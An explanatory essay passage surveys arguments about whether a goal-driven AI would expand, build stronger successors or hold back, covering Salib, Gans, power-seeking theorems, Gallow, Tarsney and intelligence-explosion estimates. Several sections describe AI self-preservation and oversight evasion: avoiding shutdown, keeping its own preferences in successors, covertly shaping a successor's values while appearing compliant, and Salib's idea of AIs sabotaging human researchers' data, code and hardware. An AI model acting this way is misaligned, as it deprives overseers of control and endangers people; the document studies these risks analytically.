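One objection is that an AI could copy its own goal into its successor. Humans can't do this because nobody can write down everything that humans value, but a paperclip AI's goal might be a few lines of code. Salib answers that a successor with an exact copy of the goal could still be a rival. If the first AI gets credit only for clips it makes itself, and the second only for its own, they will compete for metal, and the second will win. He grants that the conflict disappears if both get credit for every clip in the universe.

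He thinks self-centred goals would be more common, because trainers reward an AI for what it does, and rewarding it whenever anyone makes a clip would teach it very little. But an AI rewarded only for its own work might still come to care about the work regardless of who does it, just as a person whose teachers praised her drawings may enjoy other people's.

Salib's more troubling point is that a trained AI may not want what its programmers rewarded. He describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys and rewarded it only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so the AI learned to collect every key it could find. When the researchers moved it to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

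Similarly, an AI that earned rewards for making clips by bending wire might come to care about bending. If it used the same reward to train a successor, the successor might discover that casting clips was more efficient and come to care about casting instead. The successor would make more clips, which would please the programmers but defeat the first AI's goal. To prevent this, the first AI would have to pass on its actual goal, which training has spread across billions of parameters in a form that nobody can yet read.

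*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that today's AIs understand their own parameters no better than people do. It expects this to change, perhaps because an AI learns to edit its parameters or works out how to build a more comprehensible AI that can understand itself. It concludes that AIs that can improve themselves "probably will", since almost anyone can achieve more by being smarter. An AI with a simple goal and a readable design would have less to fear from a successor than Salib supposes. But the AI would still have to discover its present goal before it could write it into the new design, and even a goal that can be described in three words might be hard to find among billions of parameters.

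An AI could also proceed in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AIs about as capable as humans might start by building a slightly more capable successor that they could still trust. This makes each step safer, but the risks accumulate. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the AI's goal, the goal has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten steps and a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred.

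### Growing without creating a rival

An AI might avoid the problem by running more copies of itself. Every copy starts with the same goal, so the AI could do more without any new training. Salib replies that large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways that none of their members want, and that copies of an AI with a self-centred goal would compete with each other. An AI could reduce both risks by giving each copy a short task, preventing it from copying itself, and deleting it when the task is done. But an AI with a self-centred goal might still struggle to make its copies cooperate, since none of them would gain from being deleted.

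Faster hardware is another option. Salib considers this a limited and fairly safe improvement, but says it would require many actions in the physical world, perhaps including building a semiconductor factory, which would give people a chance to notice. He adds that a mind running at very high speed might develop new priorities because the world would seem so slow. That seems possible for an enormous increase in speed, but it is a weak reason to turn down a processor that is twice as fast, and an AI might reasonably accept several such doublings.

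In Gans's model, an AI avoids the control problem if it can become more powerful itself, without employing a separate AI. Gans calls such an AI an *integrated AI*. It keeps its original goal while it learns, and he says his paper can't settle whether one is possible. He concedes that if one is, Proposition 3 no longer applies and Proposition 2 again describes what the AI would do. He also says in *AI and the paperclip problem* that Bostrom's catastrophe is possible if AIs can "just do it" or can solve the control problem with perfect confidence.

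The case for specialisation doesn't support A1 as Gans states it, because A1 requires that nobody but a specialist can do the work at all, and Babbage's argument implies only that specialists would do it better. If an AI working alone needed twice as many resources to reach any given strength, c(s) would rise from 30s² to 60s². The AI would stop at a strength of 0.83, take 83 of the 100 units and keep about 42. It would do worse than with an obedient specialist, but people would still lose five sixths of what they had.

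An AI that changes itself gradually may not be able to rely on checking its own goal after each change, because if the goal has changed, the AI will judge the result by the new goal and see nothing to correct. It could instead have an unmodified copy check the goal, with the power to reverse the change. This would work while the modified AI was only slightly more capable than the copy, but less well once the modified AI could deceive or overpower it.

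### How long an AI would wait

Even if Salib is right about the danger, an AI would hold back only if it recognised the danger and couldn't yet avoid it. He therefore considers the order in which AIs will gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning an improved AI with their own goals.

If an AI can align its successors before it recognises the risk, it never pauses, because it can already avoid the risk by the time it notices it. If it recognises the risk before it can either improve itself or align its successors, it waits until it has solved alignment. In the remaining case, it learns to improve itself, then recognises the risk, and only later solves alignment, so it would improve for a while and stop once it recognised the risk.

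Salib expects AIs to recognise the risk first, then become able to improve themselves, and solve alignment last. To recognise the risk, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. To improve itself, it also has to advance the state of the art in machine learning. Alignment should be harder still, because there are many ways to build a capable AI and probably few that give it the intended goal. The evidence he had in 2024 fitted this order. Most people could follow the argument for AI risk, a few could improve AI, and nobody had solved alignment. GPT-4, then a leading language model, could explain why one AI might fear another but didn't seem very good at machine learning research.

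He predicts from this ranking that AI progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". They may not, since companies may keep developing more capable AI regardless of what the AIs prefer. He also allows that millions of human-level AIs could amount to a superintelligence if people ran them and let them coordinate freely.

The prediction depends on an AI acting on the risk if it can recognise it. GPT-4's explanations showed that it could produce the argument, but not that it had a goal to protect. An AI might also improve itself without understanding much, by trying many changes and keeping whatever worked. Salib considers this less reliable than deliberate research and doesn't count it as self-improvement in his sense. But an AI with a lot of computing power could keep trying after many failures.

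Salib's argument also predicts only a delay. Once an AI can align a successor with itself, it has strong reason to build one, and the successor will serve the AI's goal whether or not that goal is good for people. He thinks the delay would still help, because humans and human-level AIs would find alignment about equally hard, and humans might solve it first.

### When the gamble is worth taking

Gans wrote in his Digitopoly post that a paperclip AI would have to be "100 percent certain" of keeping control, or it would worry that improving itself would lead to its doom. But an optimiser doesn't need certainty, because a large enough gain can make up for a very small chance of achieving it.

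Imagine an AI that can make 1,000 clips for certain if it stays as it is. If it builds a successor, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the successor shares its goal and makes 10¹² clips. Otherwise the successor takes everything, and only one clip ever gets made. An AI that values every clip equally builds the successor, because doing so yields about a million clips on average, even though the attempt will almost certainly fail.

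An AI with a logarithmic goal is more careful, because multiplying the number of clips by ten always adds the same amount of value. One clip is worth 0, a thousand are worth 3 and a trillion are worth 12. A gamble that yields a trillion clips with probability p, and one clip otherwise, is therefore worth 12p. The AI would prefer it to a certain thousand clips only if p exceeds 25 per cent.

| How the AI values clips | Chance of success it needs |
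|---|---|
| Every clip equally | One in a billion |
| By the square root of the number | One in 33,000 |
| By the logarithm of the number | 25 per cent |
| Only the first 1,000 clips | Certainty |

Here, diminishing value determines whether the AI accepts almost any gamble or rejects most of them, whereas it didn't matter under certainty in the one-period model. So Gans's claim about certainty is right for an AI with a modest goal it can already achieve, but badly wrong for one that wants as many clips as possible.

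Proposition 3 holds because the gamble has no chance of success. The power-seeking AI always keeps everything, so no prize is large enough to justify building it. If the chance is small but not zero, whether the gamble is worthwhile depends on the size of the prize. In the example with c(s) = 30s², power was worth 70 units. An AI that could get 10 units through trade, and would end up with nothing if it lost control, would need a chance of success above one in seven to prefer the gamble, even if it valued every unit equally. People who expect AIs to take such gambles usually have a much larger prize in mind, such as the resources of a galaxy.

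A paperclip AI also has less reason than humans do to leave the job of building a successor to someone else. A person who isn't sure how to build a safe AI can wait for other people, who share many of her values, to work it out. If the paperclip AI never builds a successor, probably nobody else will fill the universe with paperclips.

But the AI may be able to improve its chances by waiting. Suppose that ten years of research would raise the probability of success from 1 to 90 per cent, while the AI faces a shutdown hazard of 0.1 a year. It has a 37 per cent chance of surviving that long, so its chance of success is about 33 per cent if it waits and 1 per cent if it doesn't. If its chance today were already 50 per cent, it would do better to build the successor immediately. So an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon has reason to take a risk that a more secure AI would put off.

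If an AI gambles on building a successor it cannot control, people may be no better off when the gamble fails than when it succeeds. If an AI that wants paperclips builds a successor that turns out to want staples, the first AI and everyone else lose everything.

### When other AIs face the same choice

Several AIs might each prefer that none of them build a stronger successor, yet build one anyway for fear that another would do it first. Salib thinks AIs could avoid this more easily than humans could. They might show each other their code, and exact copies could partly predict each other's plans. There might also be very few such AIs at first.

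How hard it would be to cooperate depends on whether the risks add together. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) analyses a game in which each of two players decides whether to start a process of AI self-improvement. He has companies or countries in mind, but the same game applies to two AIs. A player gains 1 by starting a process, and each process causes expected damage of r to both players.

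If the risks are additive, starting the process changes a player's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other player does. When r is above 1, neither starts, even without an agreement. When r is between ½ and 1, both start and both end up worse off than if neither had, which is the Prisoner's Dilemma. At r = ¾, for example, each loses ½.

Conitzer then supposes that the risks don't add up, because self-improvement either destroys everything or is harmless, no matter how many players start it. With r at 1½, a player who expects the other to refrain should also refrain. But if the other is going to start anyway, the damage will be the same whether or not the player joins in, and joining in at least brings the benefit. Both refraining and both starting are therefore stable outcomes. Salib's AIs, which would each refuse to improve if they were alone, would be in this position if one bad successor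 could ruin all of them. They would need to trust each other, but none of them would gain by breaking an agreement that the others kept.

Humans might go on building better AIs even if every existing AI refused to. Salib suggests that the AIs could try to stop them by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. The AIs would have an extra reason to do this because companies tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. Salib presents this sabotage as a way AIs might keep people from destroying themselves. It would also require AIs that could override human decisions without being caught, the kind of power Gans's AI is supposed to avoid. An AI's fear of stronger AIs could therefore make it more dangerous to people, even if it never improved itself.

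### What AI systems choose for their successors

Little direct evidence exists yet on whether an AI would decline to build a stronger one. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked a commercially available AI to train as large a language model from scratch as it could. It did so after a single prompt. When he asked it to improve the result, it tried and evaluated various changes, apparently with some success. The model it built was far weaker than the AI itself, so even the AI that Salib imagines would have had no reason to refuse.

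Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, asked five language models what they would do with a much more capable successor. In the scenario, the model has developed the successor on its operator's instructions and is about to retire. It can make the successor a continuation of itself, have it put the old model's instructions above the operator's, or have it follow the operator. The models chose to have the successor follow the operator in 96 per cent of their answers.

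This suggests that these models may lack the motive that Gans and Salib rely on. An AI that wants its own goal to survive has reason to fear a successor that obeys someone else. But an AI that does what its operator asks will build that successor on request, so the obedience that makes a model safer could also remove its reason to hold back.

In another scenario, however, the model had to decide whether its successor would keep the model's current preferences or get different ones, and no backup of the model would remain. The same models kept their own preferences in about 98 per cent of answers. They seem to have been willing to let the operator direct the successor, but unwilling to give it different preferences.

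Hao and Ho also trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" referred to, none of which mentioned what the model wanted. The original models chose to make the successor a continuation of themselves in 4 per cent of answers. Versions that learned to identify with their objective did so in 44 per cent, and versions that learned to identify with their preferences or model family did so about as often. But versions that identified with their exact parameters or a single running process, which a successor could not share, mostly still chose the operator.

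The versions that identified with their objective were also the most willing to be replaced. They approved 95 per cent of proposals to shut them down and hand their work to an identical system, compared with 47 per cent for the original models. This is close to how an optimiser with a goal about the world should behave, since its goal is met whichever machine makes the clips. It would have reason to resist a successor only if the successor might have a different goal.

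All of these answers come from multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and Hao and Ho caution that they measure models' stated choices, not their behavior. None of the successor scenarios let the model choose to build nothing, so the results can't confirm or refute Salib's prediction.

An AI working for a company may also have the option of secretly shaping its successor's values, which neither Gans nor Salib discusses at length. *Alignment Pretraining (2026)* includes a test question in which a model can make its successor loyal to the model's own values while the successor appears to follow the official specification. An AI that could do this reliably would have solved the problem that Salib expects to hold it back.

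## The case that expansion is not the default

Gans and Salib look for reasons why an AI would hold back even though expanding would otherwise serve its goal. Several philosophers question the more basic assumptions that an AI with an unknown goal would probably expand, or that one with a modest goal would need to. Much of the dispute concerns a mathematical result about what most goals favour.

### What most goals favour

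Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, model an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent follows whichever policy collects the most reward. They take a reward function, shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. Most goals favour an action, in this sense, if at least as many shuffled versions favour it as favour the alternative, whichever numbers we start with.

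Suppose a robot can either shut down permanently or go through a door to three rooms, any of which it can stay in forever. It cares only about its long-run average reward. The rewards for shutdown and the three rooms are 1, 2, 3 and 4, in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in only six of the 24 possible orders, so in the other 18 the robot does better by staying on. With a thousand rooms, shutdown would be best in only about one order in a thousand.

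Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man, in a position where going left means death. The other directions keep thousands of outcomes open, so most reward functions favour not going left, even though most of them are very different from the game's usual score.

Here, the *power* of a state means the average reward an agent could obtain from that state onward, across a range of goals. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of ½, because the robot has to take whatever reward comes with it. A patient robot that can choose the best of three rooms has a power of ¾.

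The theorems support investment less strongly than they may seem to. They show that patient agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown. An agent that cares only about the next step has no such tendency. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense.

Gaining power is not always the best choice, even for a patient agent. In one example, an agent can move to a position with a power of ¾ or to one with a power of ⅔, but the more powerful position is best for only a third of goals. Building a new furnace could likewise be the wrong choice for an AI that already has a quicker way to reach its goal.

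### From most goals to the goals of a trained system

Counting shuffles gives every shuffle the same weight, but engineers don't choose goals at random. If training gave 95 out of 100 robots a goal that ranked shutdown first, those 95 would accept shutdown, even though 18 of the 24 orders favour resisting it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some shuffles may be more likely than others and that designers try to specify good rewards, but they reply that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That could well be true, but the count doesn't measure how hard it is.

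The original theorems also assume an agent that finds the best policy, which real systems rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the reasoning to any decision rule based only on the expected utility of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power for most settings of the reward function, to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on.

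That condition matters because a system may learn to pursue something else. The AI that Salib describes earned rewards for opening chests but learned to seek keys. Such departures don't necessarily make an AI acquire less, since that AI kept collecting keys it had no use for. But they mean that a forecast has to rest on which goals training tends to produce, not on a count of reward functions.

### Choices made with random desires

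In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow argues that a superintelligent AI with random desires would have no general tendency to seek technology or resources. He grants the defenders of expansion that such an AI would have desires and that we should treat them as random. He considers it fair to doubt both assumptions, since an AI trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than any of countless other things.

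Gallow's agent, Sia, assigns some value to each way the world could turn out. He assumes that we expect the same value for every world, that each value is as likely to lie above that expectation as below it by the same amount, and that learning one value gives us no information about the others. His Proposition 3 states that, under these assumptions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one option as another, for any two options. If she can either make clips now or build a furnace first, the two choices are equally likely from the perspective of anyone who doesn't know her desires.

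With three or more options, Sia leans slightly towards those that leave less to chance. Suppose she can use her wire now, with a known result, or begin one of two research projects, each with two equally likely results. If the values follow a bell curve, she is about 37 per cent likely to use the wire now and about 32 per cent likely to begin each project. However, she is still 63 per cent likely to begin some project, because there are two of them. Such a forecast depends on how finely we divide the options.

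Gallow adds that Sia can't easily predict what she would choose after becoming more intelligent, so a preference for predictable results might even count against improving herself. But we can sometimes predict that an agent will succeed without being able to predict its moves. Arbital gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Weaker players couldn't predict its moves, but they could be confident that it would win. Sia might likewise expect a smarter version of herself to get what she wants, even if Sia can't predict how.

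An agent with random desires does tend to keep them. Suppose such an agent, Sia, can either keep her desires and later choose between A and B, or adopt new ones that would make her choose A. Keeping them lets her pick the better of two outcomes instead of getting only one. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

Sia also tends to choose options that lead to more choices later. If she must take one of ten prizes offered on successive days, only one of her ten possible plans takes the first prize, so she will probably wait. This looks like modest support for investment, since a general-purpose factory also keeps more options open, but Gallow warns against reading too much into it. The same tendency would favour continuing a game of Russian roulette over leaving it, because survivors get to choose again. He concludes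 that these tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

Gallow's argument depends heavily on how he describes outcomes. He treats a hundred clips made with the old machine and a hundred made with a new furnace as different worlds, so Sia might love one and hate the other. His reason is that an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its work to seize resources. But a paperclip AI by definition cares only about the clips. For an AI that mostly cares about results, the furnace makes new results possible without changing the value of the old ones, so the two choices are no longer equally likely. Gallow's argument is convincing against the claim that rationality alone leads agents to expand, but less convincing about an AI that people have trained to get results.

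### When more capacity makes more outcomes possible

Tarsney lets different paths lead to the same outcome, and reaches a conclusion more favourable to expansion. He assumes that his random agent maximises expected utility, that every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, that no goal is ruled out, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something. He describes a position by the *lotteries* available to an agent in it. Each lottery assigns a probability to every possible outcome.

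If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the position would let the agent do better whatever it wanted, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept some risk to get there. Money, energy and computing power might come close to this. Defenders of expansion therefore have a proof for investments that improve the prospects of every goal and give up nothing.

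Few investments add possible outcomes without removing others. An AI that uses ten tonnes of wire for research can't also make clips from it today. Tarsney accepts that real agents will rarely, if ever, face options that meet his two conditions exactly, though some may meet them approximately. He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

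His proof compares two kinds of power. An agent facing ten possible outcomes can either eliminate one, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to 25 per cent, leaving each of the others at about 8 per cent. The table shows the agent's chance of getting an outcome it likes.

| What the agent likes | Eliminating one outcome | Boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of the ten outcomes | 100% | 92% |
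| Only one of the ten | 11% | 25% |

An AI that is easy to please would rather protect itself against the one bad result than boost the one good result, and an AI that is hard to please would prefer the opposite. So even if we knew that an AI would invest, we might not know which of these it would invest in.

An AI might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an AI's goals, it is as likely to like power as to dislike it, so AIs may still tend to seek power in general. But we usually know something about how a system was trained, and Tarsney says he has given no reason to think the goals of actual AI systems are random.

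An agent's power also doesn't always come at others' expense. In Tarsney's example, several friends are ordering a pizza, and each has complete power over the order because the others would go along with whatever toppings that friend suggested. When people want different things and won't give way, one person's power does limit another's. Tarsney leaves open how often this would lead an AI to disempower people.

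### What an agent would give up for more resources

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) states the defenders' expectation that suitably strategic and intelligent agents would, by default, have instrumental incentives to gain and keep power. Gallow finds the word "incentives" ambiguous. It could mean that an agent would benefit from having power, or that it would be rational for the agent to try to get it. For example, a billion dollars would help him with his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad makes a similar distinction, and adds that an AI would have to care remarkably little about the consequences to accept disempowering humanity in order to gain power.

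Some people have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligence would find resources and technology much cheaper to acquire. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so they are assuming something about the AI's desires. But some costs require assuming very little about them. If the AI wants clips, building a furnace uses wire that it could have made into clips, and a better engineer would need less wire for the furnace. Greater ability would therefore make investment cheaper for many goals, although it would also make those goals cheaper to reach directly.

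The philosopher Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action, and does so if it makes success more probable. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but this isn't alarming because an AI would rarely have only those two options. People could even prevent such a choice from arising by guaranteeing every agent, human or artificial, a basic income.

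Sharadin thinks that for many goals, extreme resources make success no more likely than moderate resources do, which undercuts the alarming comparison. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, a million dollars makes him no more likely to succeed than one dollar does. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would always have a use for more resources, but nobody has shown that most goals are like that, and Bostrom's argument was supposed to work without knowing the goal. The objection holds against the claim that nearly all goals favour unlimited acquisition, but it doesn't apply if a company gives its AI an open-ended goal such as making as much money as possible.

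Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise, with some sympathy, the possibility that AIs want power but not enough to cause human extinction. A state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it places some value on the people in other states. If an AI had a modest concern for people, however, the cheap-lunch theorems imply that this concern would be sure to protect them only if it outweighed what the AI could gain by ignoring them.

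### An AI that has made its million clips

An AI with a fixed target might still not stop. If told to make a million paperclips, it might go on checking its count forever, like Bostrom's AI with its 32. The AI that wanted 100 units in the earlier model could stop only because it knew exactly how many it had made.

Each further check helps less than the one before, though. If the AI has a 1 per cent doubt about its count, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, the first check removes 0.9 percentage points and the second removes 0.09.

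| Check | Doubt left | Gain in probability of success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.0001% | 0.0009 |

If the AI cares only about having a million clips, every check is worth making, so it never stops checking. Suppose its goal also includes saving resources and effort, so that each check is as bad for it as losing 0.05 percentage points of its probability of success. It then stops after two checks. Even if each check were only as bad as losing a one-in-a-trillion chance of success, it would stop after ten.

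The AI would therefore keep checking forever only if the penalty for using resources on each check were zero or fell as fast as the gains do. The penalty is more likely to rise. Counting again with the same camera can't reveal a fault in the camera, so at some point the AI would need new instruments, and perhaps new science to build them. This is a reason to stop sooner if resource use is penalized, but a reason to invest if it isn't.

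Defenders of expansion can reply that an AI's score includes no penalty for using resources unless someone adds one. A score that counts only paperclips, for example, has no term for electricity. Having several goals, as Thorstad expects, would discourage checking for a while, because wire used to check one product couldn't go into another. But if every goal had a fixed target and the AI had met them all, checking would no longer take resources from anything else. To stop for good, the AI would have to be averse to resource use itself or have another use for resources that never runs out, and that other use could itself be a reason to expand.

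So a fixed target doesn't prevent endless expansion on its own, but adding even a small penalty for using resources can. The penalty must also cover everything people care about. An AI penalized for using steel but not electricity might run computer simulations forever to check its clips, and build power stations to supply them.

### Accepting a good enough result

An AI could also stop because it settles for a plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Suppose it accepts any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of producing a million clips. Once its chance of success reaches 99 per cent, it has no reason to check again, even if checking would use no resources.

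But this rule doesn't exclude extravagant plans. Taking over the steel industry might also give the AI a 99 per cent chance of making its clips. The AI's behaviour depends on how it chooses among the plans that satisfy the rule.

An AI that settles for a good enough plan might choose at random among the acceptable ones. Suppose the robot with three rooms accepts any final state with a reward of at least 3, and tosses a coin to pick between the two that qualify. Across all 24 orderings of the rewards, it still chooses shutdown only a quarter of the time, the same as when it picked the best state. This is why a result like that of *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* can apply to agents that settle for less than the best. If most acceptable plans involve expansion, a random choice will probably be one of them. An AI that considers familiar plans first and takes the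 first acceptable one is much less likely to expand, because it would consider running its existing factory before taking over an industry.

The AI might instead choose the acceptable plan that takes the least effort. Defenders of expansion object that this plan might be to build a powerful helper. Suppose running the factory takes ten units of the AI's own effort and has a 97 per cent chance of success. Building a second AI that makes as many clips as possible takes two units and has a 99 per cent chance of producing at least a million. The first AI would build the helper and stop work, and the helper would then use everything it could reach. This would still satisfy the first AI's goal, which was to have a good chance of making at least a million clips and set no upper limit.

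The objection holds only if the AI can build such a helper and rely on it. If there were only a 90 per cent chance that the helper would want clips, the plan would fall below the 95 per cent standard, and the AI would run the factory itself. Salib expects the difficulty of passing on a goal to restrain ambitious AIs, and it would therefore restrain this one too, until the AI learned to pass on its goal reliably.

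A more lasting solution would be for the AI to count the helper's use of resources as part of the plan. The factory would then use far fewer resources than the helper, and an AI looking for the acceptable plan that uses the least would choose it. But its designers would have to make it count what its helpers use, what their helpers use, and what anyone else uses because of them. Settling for a good enough result is an alternative to expansion for an AI that tries ordinary plans first or counts all this resource use, but not for every AI that settles.

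## How quickly the returns to investment fall

With r(θ) = 20√θ, the paperclip AI stopped after extracting 200 units because further investment would have used more resources than it brought in. In the more general function r(θ) = 20θ^b, the exponent b sets how quickly returns fall, and small changes in b greatly change how much the AI extracts before stopping.

| b | What doubling the investment adds to extraction | Investment at which the AI stops | Units extracted by then |
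|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 100 | 200 |
| 0.6 | 52% | 500 | 830 |
| 0.7 | 62% | 6,600 | 9,400 |
| 0.8 | 74% | 1.05 million | 1.31 million |
| 0.9 | 87% | 3.6 trillion | 4.0 trillion |
| 1 | 100% | no stopping point | all of X |

For b below 1, the AI stops investing at θ = (20b)^(1/(1−b)). At b = 1, each unit invested returns 20 regardless of how many the AI has already invested, so it keeps investing until it reaches X.

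In a world with a million units of resources, an AI with b = 0.7 would leave 99 per cent untouched, while an AI with b = 0.8 would take everything. Yet the two could easily look alike in noisy data, because doubling investment would raise extraction by 62 per cent in the first case and 74 per cent in the second.

No one has measured b directly, since no AI has gathered resources on this scale. The closest evidence comes from human-directed investment in research and in production, which may behave quite differently. In their review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines able to copy themselves would raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions, while automating research alone might not.

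### Research that gets harder

In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues asked whether ideas were getting harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research. The research can still be worthwhile, because a chipmaker, for example, may gain from each improvement even if it needs many more engineers to achieve it.

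AI research could differ from crop research because the AI it produces can do further AI research. Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research. The *research return* is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles.

| Research return | Effort for the next doubling, compared with the last | Time for the next doubling, compared with the last |
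|---|---|---|
| ½ | 4 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 2 times | the same |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, but with a research return above 1, the research force grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. If the return is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, all later doublings fit into the following two and a half years. Something outside the model would have to slow growth before then.

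Most of the literature is about whether the research return is above 1, because that is the condition for an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up. But an AI can have good reason to invest even if progress doesn't speed up. In the paperclip example with a constant growth rate, the AI still spent 18 of its 20 years expanding the factory. So evidence against an intelligence explosion is only weak evidence that an AI would stop investing early.

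### Estimates for AI research

The estimates lie on both sides of 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a roughly even chance that automated software research would keep accelerating, because doubling research effort has generally more than doubled software performance. More recent work has tried to quantify this judgement.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return, based on historical data from three subfields of AI. If the return stayed that high after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial.

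Using a single number for the returns to research implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible, since no number of first-year students would match the best AI researchers. He separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. In his model, the slower of the two determines the pace. The possible gains also depend on how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. With the value he uses for this, AI that can do half the tasks could raise research output to at most six times what people achieve alone, even with unlimited computing power. At 90 per cent of tasks, the ceiling would be about 370 times.

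Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress accelerates without limit in 49 per cent of his simulations, including none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Most of what he could learn would come from studying efficiency, where existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

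Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough today, while people still do much of the work. They multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort;
- how much research effort rises with AI capability;
- how much AI capability rises with algorithmic efficiency.

Progress accelerates on its own if the product of the three quantities is above one. The first is assumed to be 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and the third about 6.5. The second must then be at least 0.15. This means each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests, must make research at least about 15 per cent more productive.

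Almost no direct evidence exists on that number. For a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so the fourfold gain works out at about 9 per cent a point, compounded. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very probably too high, so they conclude that progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration. They also think the gain per point is increasing.

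The conclusion is sensitive to the first quantity. One of the estimates they list is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. If that were right and their other figures held, the threshold would fall to between 7 and 8 per cent, so 9 per cent would exceed it. But research inputs may have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" in a note for the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

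Anthropic's figures on its own research show a much faster change. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. They still judge that productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

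Tadepalli's model helps explain how the share could rise so far without a comparable rise in the pace of research. If AI could do only 26 per cent of research tasks, unlimited computing power would raise output to at most 2.2 times the human level. Anthropic's measure differs from his because it counts the work AI did, not the work it could have done, but the comparison shows how much the remaining tasks can limit output.

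### Where the gains might run out

AI research also needs computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. The answer depends heavily on the choice of model. If experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, extra labour can't make up for the shortage, and a huge automated workforce would be mostly idle for lack of chips. Training runs, which can last three months or more, may add another delay that extra researchers can't remove.

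Returns may also fall suddenly instead of gradually. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that each take half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process twice as efficient saves a quarter of the total, but making it a million times as efficient still saves just under half. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary "growth spurts" for this reason. An AI in this position should invest heavily at first and then turn to something else, so a high return today would be a poor guide to how much it would invest in total.

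One experiment compares the returns that people and AI agents get from spending the same money on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants have made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR (2026) interviewed two frequent contributors and estimated that a further 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. The work required seems to have stayed about the same since January 2025, which surprised METR because one would expect each gain to take more work than the last. METR considers these estimates very uncertain.

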